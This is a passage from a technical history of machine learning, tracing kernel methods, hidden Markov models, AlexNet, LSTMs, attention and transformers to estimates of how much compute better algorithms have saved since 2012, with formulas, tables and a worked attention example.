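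The kernel trick needs much more computation and memory as the training set grows, because the second sum above contains a term for every pair of examples. The matrix of kernel values has 53 million entries for 7,300 examples and 3.6 billion for 60,000. For 1.2 million examples, it would have 1.4 trillion entries and fill nearly 6 terabytes at four bytes each. Cortes and Vapnik avoided storing the full matrix by training on one portion of the data at a time and carrying the support vectors forward, but the number of support vectors also grows. Their classifiers with products of up to four pixels had an average of 165 support vectors in the postal test and about 1,800 in the larger one, though the larger test's images were also bigger and unprocessed. A classifier has to compare every new image with all its support vectors. A neural network keeps the same number of parameters however many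 examples it trains on, and the time for one pass through the data grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

People also have to choose the kernel before training. The machine learns how much weight to give each example, but it can't learn new features.

### Speech, images and translation before 2012

Speech recognisers relied on hidden Markov models. Such a model treats speech as the product of a hidden sequence of states, each of which is a part of a speech sound. Roughly every hundredth of a second, the model stays in its state or moves to another, and the state produces a frame, a short list of numbers that describes the sound at that moment. The joint probability of the states s and the frames x is

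P(s, x) = Πₜ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ | sₜ).

A speech recogniser searches for the most likely sentence by combining the probability of the sound given the words with the probability of the words themselves. Most systems modelled the sound with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation fits the curves by repeatedly estimating which curve produced each frame of audio and then refitting each curve to its frames. This work is easy to divide among many computers. With enough curves, a mixture can match any distribution, and Hinton and colleagues concede that new methods had trouble beating it.

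Mixtures of simple bell curves are inefficient at modelling some kinds of data. Points near the surface of a sphere, for example, can be described with a few numbers, but a mixture needs a very large number of curves to cover them. Speech has this kind of structure, since a few movements of the mouth and throat produce hundreds of measured numbers. Engineers made speech easier for the mixtures to model by converting the sound into coefficients that were roughly independent of each other. When researchers later gave deep networks less processed sound on a small test, the error in recognising speech sounds fell by 1.7 percentage points. The conversion had apparently suited the mixtures but discarded information that a network could use.

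In computer vision, people designed the features themselves. SIFT, a widely used method, divides a patch of an image into 16 squares and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers. A program then summarised each image's patches in one long list and trained a classifier, often a support vector machine, on these lists, so only the last steps involved learning. Many in the field thought this was how it should be. Around 2012, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

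Translation programs used n-gram models, which estimate the probability of a word from the few words before it. With three-word sequences, the probability of c after a and b is the number of times "a b c" occurs in a body of text, divided by the number of times "a b" occurs. A vocabulary of 80,000 words allows 5 × 10¹⁴ such sequences, so even a billion words of text leave out nearly all of them. When a sequence is missing, the model has to use counts of shorter ones. It also treats words as unrelated symbols, so counts of "the cat sat" don't help it estimate the probability of "the dog sat".

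Phrase-based translation breaks the probability of a translation into the probabilities of matching phrases, according to *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017). The program looks up each phrase in a table built from translated texts and uses an n-gram model to choose a fluent combination. Counting phrases and word sequences is fast enough for enormous collections of text. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) lists translated texts with about 1.4 billion French words for a 2014 English–French contest, and another 712 million words of French newspaper text for the n-gram model.

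### AlexNet

The 2012 ImageNet contest required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled ones. Entries were scored by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won with an error of 15.3%, while the second-best entry, which used hand-designed features, had 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven neural networks, two of which had also trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. Five networks without this extra data had an error of 16.4%, and a single one had 18.2%, which was 8 percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

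That network, now known as AlexNet, has five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit receives input from the whole layer below. It has 60 million parameters. Training took about 90 passes through the images and five to six days on two graphics processors. These chips were made for video games and do many multiplications at once.

Convolution made a network of this size possible. AlexNet's first layer applies 96 detectors, each 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, across the image, which takes about 35,000 weights. If each of the layer's 290,400 outputs had its own weight for every input number, the layer would need 44 billion weights. The convolutional layers hold few of the network's parameters, but removing any of the middle ones raised the error of its single best guess by about 2 percentage points.

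Krizhevsky and his colleagues replaced S-shaped curves with the rectified linear unit, which outputs max(0, x). Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so the error signal passes back through an active unit without shrinking. With this change, a small test network reached a given error in one-sixth as many training steps. They drew the starting weights at random from a narrow bell curve and gave many units a positive starting bias, so that those units would receive positive inputs and could learn from the beginning.

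The network was also at risk of memorising its training images. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, far too few to determine 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and his colleagues therefore trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the large layers with probability ½ at every training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of steps needed to train the network, so it used extra computation to get more out of the same images.

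AlexNet's result came partly from old ideas, since convolution and backpropagation were over twenty years old. Rectified linear units and dropout were recent, but either could have run on much older computers. On the 2010 contest's images, AlexNet's top-5 error was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier published result. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that a way of rescaling neighbouring outputs reduced the error by 1.2 points, and a change in how the network pools them by 0.3. Using a second processor to double the number of detectors in most convolutional layers reduced it by another 1.2. Most of the gap therefore came from having a large trained network at all, which required the faster-learning units, the chips and the labelled dataset together, and AlexNet's makers called the dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

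### Speech recognition in 2012

The 2012 speech paper by Hinton and colleagues pooled results from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The researchers replaced only the Gaussian mixtures with neural networks and kept the hidden Markov model. An older recogniser still had to label every training frame with one of that model's states before a network could learn from it.

The clearest comparison uses Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The network took in 11 neighbouring frames, passed them through seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and gave a probability for each of 9,304 states.

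| Acoustic model | Training speech | Parameters | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | 29 million | 27.4% |
| Network, 1 hidden layer, 1 frame | 309 hours | 44 million | 29.4% |
| Network, 1 hidden layer, 11 frames | 309 hours | 45 million | 25.7% |
| Network, 7 hidden layers, 11 frames | 309 hours | 45 million | 19.6% |
| The same with better state labels and small weights removed | 309 hours | 15 million | 18.5% |
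| Gaussian mixtures, adapted to each speaker | 2,000 hours | 102 million | 18.6% |

The simplest network did worse than the mixtures, although it had more parameters. Increasing the number of hidden layers from one to seven, with the parameter count unchanged, lowered the error by 6.1 points, more than all the other steps combined.

The deep network also matched a system trained on over six times as much speech, a large gain in sample efficiency, but it was less computationally efficient. Its training was much harder to divide among many machines, and it initially took 1.6 seconds to recognise one second of speech. Engineers cut that to 0.21 seconds by storing the weights in 8 bits and using faster processor instructions.

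Layer-by-layer pretraining mattered less than its inventors had expected. To get around bad starting weights, they first trained each layer without labels to model the output of the layer below, then used backpropagation on the whole network. The success of this method brought speech researchers back to deep networks. But it lowered the error on the Switchboard speech benchmark by less than 1 point. Hinton and colleagues also found that choosing the random starting weights carefully saved about as much training time with less effort. AlexNet did not use this kind of pretraining.

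### Translation in 2014

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, translated English into French without a phrase table. One LSTM, a type of recurrent network, converts the English sentence into 8,000 numbers. A second LSTM starts from those numbers and produces the French words one by one, each with a probability that depends on the words before it. Together, the two LSTMs have 384 million parameters, and training them on 12 million sentence pairs took about ten days on eight graphics processors.

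The usual measure, BLEU, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One pair of LSTMs, English in normal order | 26.2 |
| One pair of LSTMs, English reversed | 30.6 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| Five pairs averaged, English reversed | 34.8 |
| Baseline's 1,000 best candidates, rescored by five pairs | 36.5 |
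| Best contest system | 37.0 |

Reversing the English sentence puts its first words close to the first French words. The error signal then has a shorter path between them, so the network learns the connection more easily. Even so, a single network scored 2.7 points below Moses, a standard phrase-based program run with its default settings. Five networks together beat Moses but not the best contest system, a much less decisive result than AlexNet's. However, the networks could produce only 80,000 French words and lost points for any word outside that vocabulary. Networks soon had more layers. In 2017, *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* listed a score of 41.2 for an LSTM system with eight layers for reading English and eight for writing French.

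### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that such changes follow a pattern in which researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but later holds progress back, and methods that use ever more computation eventually win. In his account, hidden Markov models had themselves won this way in the 1970s, when they beat speech programs based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep networks later went further in the same direction. In vision, he writes, researchers have discarded SIFT and similar features.

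The support vector machine fits this account only in part. It was a general learning method with almost no knowledge of images, and in 1995 it beat a network designed for them. It later lost to neural networks, so generality was not enough. Sutton's other condition, that a method must keep benefiting as computation grows, explains the outcome better, because the kernel matrix made training on large datasets require so much computation.

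Convolution is harder to reconcile with Sutton's argument. He says that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but without convolution AlexNet's first layer would have needed 44 billion weights instead of 35,000. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* defends the design on the grounds that a model needs "lots of prior knowledge to compensate for all the data we do not have". Training on mirror images also relied on human knowledge, such as that a reversed cat is still a cat. In Sutton's favour, *Headroom for AI development* points out that transformers have since displaced convolutional networks, so this knowledge too may have been mainly a substitute for data and computation. But nobody in 2012 could have trained AlexNet without it. The methods that neural networks displaced had used human knowledge to fix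 a program's features in advance, whereas convolution used it to cut the number of weights and left the features to training.

### Better with scale, but not always cheaper

With 7,300 images of digits, a support vector machine made fewer errors than a convolutional network and trained faster. In 2012, a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs made far fewer errors than its competitors. These results suggest that the advantage of convolutional networks grows with the amount of training data, but the evidence is indirect because the two tests used different images and the competitors in 2012 used hand-designed features. The speech results show no steady trend. Networks cut the error by 16% with 24 hours of training speech, 7% with 50 hours, 33% with 309 hours and 9% with 1,400 hours, on four different tasks.

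There is better evidence that the networks could still improve. AlexNet improved whenever its makers enlarged it or trained it longer, and they expected faster chips and bigger datasets to improve it further. By 2015, deeper networks on better hardware had cut the error by another factor of three. Later networks also matched AlexNet's accuracy with a small fraction of its training compute.

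## From recurrent networks to the transformer, 1997 to 2020

AlexNet takes in images of a fixed size, but sentences and recordings vary in length, and the meaning of a word can depend on another word far away. Until 2017, most neural networks for such data were recurrent, which means they carry a summary of the input so far from one step to the next. They had trouble learning connections between distant words. The LSTM reduced this problem in 1997, and attention reduced it further in 2014. The transformer, introduced in 2017, uses attention without recurrence.

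### Recurrent networks and their gradients

At step t, a recurrent network combines the new input xₜ with its own previous state hₜ₋₁:

hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b).

The state is a vector, or list of numbers. W and U are matrices of weights, and b is another vector of parameters. The network uses the same W, U and b at every step, so it can process a text of any length with a fixed number of parameters.

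To train the network, a program treats each step as a layer and runs backpropagation through all of them, so a sentence of 50 words becomes a network 50 layers deep. The error signal from the last word passes through W once for every step on its way back to the first. Because every layer has the same weights, any shrinking or growth of the signal tends to compound, whereas in an ordinary deep network a layer that enlarges the signal can make up for one that shrinks it.

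A network with one unit, no input and no tanh shows how fast this happens. Its state is hₜ = whₜ₋₁, so a small change in h₀ changes hₜ by wᵗ times as much. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 0.00003 for w = 0.9 and about 14,000 for w = 1.1.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived conditions for vanishing and exploding gradients with a full recurrent weight matrix W. Long-range gradients vanish if W stretches every vector by a factor of less than 1/γ, where γ is the maximum slope of the activation function. This limit is 1 for tanh and 4 for the logistic function. Gradients can explode only if W stretches some vectors by more than this limit.

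Exploding gradients are easier to fix. They create steep walls in the loss, where a single update can move the parameters far away from good values. Pascanu and his colleagues proposed clipping the gradient, which means shrinking it to a threshold length whenever it is longer, without changing its direction. Clipping does nothing for vanishing gradients, because the gradient is a sum of contributions from all earlier steps and the recent ones far outweigh the distant ones. Keeping W small also prevents explosions, but then any trace of an early input dies out exponentially in the forward pass.

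### The gates of the LSTM

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, gave the network a second state, the cell c, which changes by addition. In the version that later became standard, apart from some optional connections, the LSTM computes

zₜ = tanh(W₁xₜ + R₁yₜ₋₁ + b₁)

iₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + R₂yₜ₋₁ + b₂)

fₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + R₃yₜ₋₁ + b₃)

oₜ = σ(W₄xₜ + R₄yₜ₋₁ + b₄)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ

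yₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where σ is the logistic function, whose output lies between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector z holds new content. The input gate i controls how much of it enters the cell, the forget gate f controls how much of the old content stays, and the output gate o controls how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", one entry of the cell could record that the subject is plural. The input gate would open at "keys", the forget gate would stay near 1 over the next three words, and the output gate would open when the verb is due.

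The equation for cₜ helps training because the error signal along the cell is multiplied only by fₜ at each step, not by a weight matrix or slope. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, 37% of the signal is left after 100 steps. The 1997 design had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing f at 1, so the signal along the cell did not shrink. *Long Short-Term Memory* describes networks that learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. A later version added the forget gate so that the network could clear a cell in the middle of a continuous stream. Error signals also travel through y and the R matrices, where they can still vanish or explode.

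By 2015, LSTMs led the field in tasks from handwriting recognition to language modelling, and researchers had proposed many variants. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales, tuning each separately. After 5,400 training runs, which took about 15 years of processor time, they found that no variant was significantly better than the standard. Removing the forget gate or the tanh before the output hurt performance most. The experiments tested changes to one part of the LSTM at a time, so they could not show whether networks for sequences were near their limit. Within two years, a design with no recurrence brought the next large improvement.

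### Attention as a supplement to recurrence

The 2014 translation system by Sutskever and colleagues compressed every English sentence, whatever its length, into 8,000 numbers. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this fixed size was a bottleneck, because translations from such systems got rapidly worse as sentences got longer.

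Their system keeps a separate vector for every English word. One recurrent network reads the sentence forwards and another reads it backwards, and their two states at word j together form a vector hⱼ that describes the word in its context. Before the decoder, a third recurrent network, produces the French word number i, it compares its current state sᵢ₋₁ with every hⱼ:

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

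contextᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

The function a is a small neural network that scores how relevant word j is. The second line, called a softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third line takes the weighted average, which the decoder uses to choose its next word. Every step is smooth, so backpropagation can train the scoring network with the rest of the system, and nobody has to label which English word matches which French one. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it gave the most weight first to "Area", then to "Economic", then to "European".

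Bahdanau and his colleagues trained systems with and without attention on the same data for about five days each. The last column covers only test sentences whose words were all in the systems' 30,000-word vocabulary.

| System | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, known words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 30 words | 13.9 | 24.2 |
| With attention | 30 words | 21.5 | 31.4 |
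| Without attention | 50 words | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| With attention | 50 words | 26.8 | 34.2 |
| With attention, trained much longer | 50 words | 28.5 | 36.2 |
| Moses (phrase-based) | – | 33.3 | 35.6 |

Attention added between 7 and 9 points. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the attention system beat the plain system trained on sentences of up to 50. When trained on the longer sentences, the attention system's score stayed steady on test sentences of 50 words or more, where the plain system's score fell sharply. Moses still scored higher on the full test, mostly because the neural systems had a small vocabulary, though Moses also had an extra 418 million words of training text.

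### A transformer layer, step by step

Attention left the other weakness of recurrent networks in place. A program has to compute the states one after another, because h₂ requires h₁ and h₃ requires h₂, and the same holds for the backward pass (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Adding processors does not shorten this chain. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence and let each token take information directly from the others. Their basic model handles a text as follows.

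1. **Tokens and positions.** A learned table turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers. Attention alone takes no account of word order, so the model adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Its entries are sin(p/10000^(2i/512)) and cos(p/10000^(2i/512)) for position p and i from 0 to 255. Some of these waves repeat every six tokens or so and others only after tens of thousands. Learned position vectors worked equally well.

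2. **Queries, keys and values.** Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens to decide how much weight each one gets, and the values are the content that it then averages.

3. **Weights.** With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

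   Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

   where d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. If the entries of queries and keys vary independently with variance 1, these dot products have variance d. With 64 entries, typical scores would be around 8 or −8, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token and have almost no slope to learn from. Dividing by √d prevents this.

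4. **Several heads.** A single average blurs information from different places, so the layer does steps 2 and 3 eight times in parallel, with separate matrices and vectors of 64 numbers. It joins the eight results into 512 numbers and multiplies them by one more matrix. In tests on German, one large head scored 0.9 BLEU less than eight, and 32 small ones scored 0.4 less.

5. **Residual connection.** The layer adds its input to the result and rescales the sum, so attention only has to supply a correction. The addition also gives the error signal a direct way back through many layers, much as the cell does in an LSTM.

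6. **Feed-forward network.** A small network with one hidden layer of 2,048 rectified linear units processes each token separately, with the same weights for all tokens. A second residual connection follows. This part has 2.1 million weights and the attention part 1.0 million, so about two-thirds of the layer's parameters take no part in moving information between tokens.

The encoder, which reads the English sentence, is a stack of six such layers. The decoder also has six layers, each with an extra attention step that takes its keys and values from the encoder, as in the system of Bahdanau and his colleagues. Language models such as GPT-2 use only a decoder, without that extra step. In a decoder, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to −∞, which gives them a weight of zero. Otherwise the model could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it.

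### Attention on three tokens

Suppose a text consists of the tokens "Anna", "lost" and "her", and each token's vector has only two numbers, (a, b). Multiplying a vector by a matrix then gives weighted sums of a and b. The matrices in this example are invented.

| Token | Vector (a, b) | Query (a + b, b) | Key (a − b, b) | Value (4a, 2b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |
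| lost | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| her | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 2) |

To update "her", the layer compares the word's query, (2, 1), with all three keys. The dot product with the key of "Anna" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. Queries have two entries, so d = 2.

| For the query of "her" | Anna | lost | her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with the key | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Divided by √2 | 1.41 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
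| Exponential | 4.11 | 0.49 | 2.03 |
| Weight (exponential divided by their sum, 6.63) | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The output for "her" is the average of the values with these weights:

0.62 × (4, 0) + 0.07 × (0, 2) + 0.31 × (4, 2) = (3.70, 0.76),

calculated from unrounded weights. Most of it comes from "Anna", which is what a reader would want from a pronoun. In a trained network, gradient descent finds matrices that produce useful weights.

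With the mask, "lost" can draw only on "Anna" and itself. Its weights are 0.67 and 0.33, and its output is (2.68, 0.66). "Anna" can draw only on itself, so its output is its own value, (4, 0). None of these calculations depends on the result of another, so a chip can do all three at once.

### Speed and short paths

Vaswani and colleagues compared types of layer by how their computational demands grow with the number of tokens, n, and the vector length, d. Convolutional layers process k neighbouring tokens at a time.

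| Layer | Work | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | nd² | n | n |
| Convolutional | knd² | constant | logₖ n at best |

Because the path length is constant, the error signal from the last word of a text reaches the first word in one step, so distance no longer weakens it. The constant number of sequential steps matters mostly for training, when all the correct words are already known and a transformer can therefore predict every position at once. It still has to generate text one token at a time.

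The first column leaves out the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, which take work proportional to nd². It therefore understates the work attention does on short texts, since for 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, n²d is only about a tenth of nd². The transformer won because its arithmetic suited the available hardware, not because it did much less arithmetic per token. Nearly all of that arithmetic consists of large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very fast. For the same reason, Vaswani and colleagues scored tokens by dot products instead of Bahdanau's small scoring network, although the two methods take similar amounts of work in theory.

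### The translation results of 2017

*Attention Is All You Need* lists these results for translation from English. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks.

| System | German BLEU | Training FLOP | French BLEU | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet (convolutional) | 23.8 | – | – | – |
| Deep-Att (recurrent) | – | – | 39.2 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT (recurrent) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
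| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE (recurrent) | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Deep-Att ensemble | – | – | 40.4 | 8.0 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

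For German, the base transformer beat the best ensemble with about 1/23 of the training compute. For French, where the training set was eight times as large, the base model did worse than every other system listed, but the big model beat the best earlier single network with about a fifth of the compute. Its lead over the ensembles is less certain, because the paper gives its French score as 41.8 in the table and 41.0 in the text, and a score of 41.0 would put it behind two of them.

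The FLOP figures are also rough estimates. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each type of chip, so the figures count idle time as computation. The base model has 65 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 25,000 tokens in each language. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with the encoder handling one language and the decoder the other, gives about 10¹⁸ FLOP, under a third of the listed figure. Recurrent networks may have left their chips idle even more. Some of the transformer's advantage may therefore come from better use of the hardware, which the table can't separate from a saving in arithmetic.

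The table also doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because it compares whole systems that different teams had tuned. Removing dropout, for example, lowered the base transformer's score by 1.2 BLEU in a separate test. A smaller experiment suggests that the design could also learn from little data. After training on 40,000 sentences, a transformer scored 91.3 at working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, compared with 88.3 for an earlier recurrent translation-style network. A recurrent network designed specifically for grammar scored slightly higher, at 91.7.

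### LSTMs and transformers as they grow

To find out where the transformer's advantage came from, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on the same web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens, and measured the loss at each position. LSTMs did as well as transformers with the same number of parameters on tokens near the beginning of a stretch, but worse on later tokens. A transformer's loss kept falling as a power law of the token's position. The LSTMs evidently learned words and short phrases well enough but made poorer use of distant context, a weakness that the LSTM's cell had eased and attention was meant to remove.

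The exact shape of the transformer mattered much less. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 at a fixed number of parameters, and the loss changed by only a few percent. In their tests, transformers that reuse the same layer several times did slightly better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of compute.

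*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared how the loss of LSTMs and transformers falls with training compute, C. The networks were trained at Amazon on up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next ten frames of sound. The reducible loss, which is the part above a fixed floor, fell as C^-0.167 for LSTMs and as C^-0.197 for transformers. Halving it therefore takes 63.5 times the compute with an LSTM and 33.7 times with a transformer. The same floor, 0.306, fitted both designs, which suggests that it comes from the recordings rather than the networks.

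With these exponents, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows as C^0.152. Ten times as much compute multiplies the gain by 1.4, and a million times as much multiplies it by about 8. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol predicted that the transformer would eventually be more efficient if the trends continued. Their evidence for a scale-dependent gain is therefore partly an extrapolation. They also did not check whether a lower loss led to better speech recognition. Gundlach and colleagues measured the corresponding gain for text in 2025.

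By 2020, transformers had also spread beyond language. Researchers at Google cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer as if they were words, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 used attention to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences.

### The price of attention

Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. By the count of Kaplan and colleagues, comparing n tokens takes n/(12d) times as much work as applying the layers' parameters, where d is the number of values in each token's vector. The smallest GPT-2 has vectors of 768 values and reads up to 1,024 tokens, so the comparisons add at most about 11%. If a model of the same width read 100,000 tokens, the comparisons would take about 11 times as much work as everything else in its layers. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested limiting attention to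 a neighbourhood of r tokens, but distant tokens would then be up to n/r steps apart again. Researchers have since proposed many other remedies.

Attention also needs memory that grows with the text, whereas a recurrent network's state stays the same size. To generate the next token, a decoder needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens in every layer, and in practice it stores them to avoid recomputing them. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, with 768 numbers in each layer's key and value, so it stores 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token. At 100,000 tokens, a model of this shape would store 1.8 billion numbers, about 15 times its number of parameters.

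## How much computation better algorithms have saved, measured since 2020

By 2020, few researchers had measured how much computation better algorithms save. Anson Ho surveyed later estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter and found that their error ranges together run from about 1.1 to 300 times less training compute each year for the same result. Much of this variation depends on what each method holds fixed.

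### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019. They counted the FLOP each one needed to match the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their copy of AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the regular improvement of computer chips, gave an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

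| Network | Saving in passes through the images | Saving in FLOP per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet but needed an eleventh of the passes. Hernandez and Brown credit the overall gain to several changes, including residual connections, sparser connections and automated searches for better designs.

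The figure of 44 is sensitive to how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30. Shrinking the step size more smoothly during training often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4, with no real difference in their final accuracy.

The choice of accuracy target matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) repeated the calculation at different accuracy levels, this time counting only a network's single best guess. The compute needed to get 60% of images right halved every 7.7 months, but the compute needed to get 88% right halved every 0.67 months, which would be a gain of about 250,000 times a year. They preferred to fit one formula to many networks at once, which gave a halving time of 9 months, with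 a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

### A formula for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They collected the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts, mostly from published papers, and extended the scaling law with a term for time:

L = A/(N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D·e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

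Here Y is a model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which parameters and data become more productive. A newer model therefore performs as if it had more parameters and data than it has. Since training compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The main version of the formula leaves out the floor E, which could not be estimated well from the data.

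By this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 20,000 in ten years, close to the 22,000 that later papers quote for 2012 to 2023. The ends of the interval give factors of 340 and more than 100 million. Even so, Ho and colleagues concluded that growth in compute had improved performance more than better algorithms had.

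The formula assumes that methods improve smoothly over time and that an improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, including some in which the exponents differed between designs or changed over time. Those versions predicted held-out results almost as well, so the data were not enough to determine whether new methods had shifted the curve of loss against compute or made it steeper.

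Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found another weakness. Some developers have better methods than others at a given time, and the quality of their methods may affect how much compute they use. If the developers with the best unpublished methods also train the largest models, the formula attributes gains from those methods to size, and the estimated rate of progress will be too high or too low. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, because growth could be as much as nine times slower than he had estimated, which would mean a gain of about 1.1 times a year instead of 3.

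Developers seem to differ widely in how much compute they need. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some need up to 61 times as much as others to reach the same capability. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its sample, while algorithmic improvements that all developers shared reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5. For capabilities well below the frontier, the compute needed fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

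### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach and colleagues used ablation experiments instead of publication records. An ablation experiment removes one part of a system, or replaces it with an older one, to find out how much that part contributes. They changed one part at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

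| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each step of a layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Gradient descent with one step size | 1.67 times |
| Marking positions by rotating queries and keys | Adding sine waves | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Newer step-size schedules | Older ones | under 1.05 times |

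These savings do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of the parts together, all except AdamW. Multiplying the separate effects would give a factor of 3.55, but the fitted curves showed only 1.33, and individual training runs gave 2.7. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each one contributed.

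Replacing the LSTM as well brought the total saving to 7.9 times at this small scale. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7 times. Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts designs, better data or better ways of splitting text into tokens, but including other researchers' estimates for these raises the total to about 76 times. The 2024 estimate was 22,000 times, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

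### A transformer advantage that grows with compute

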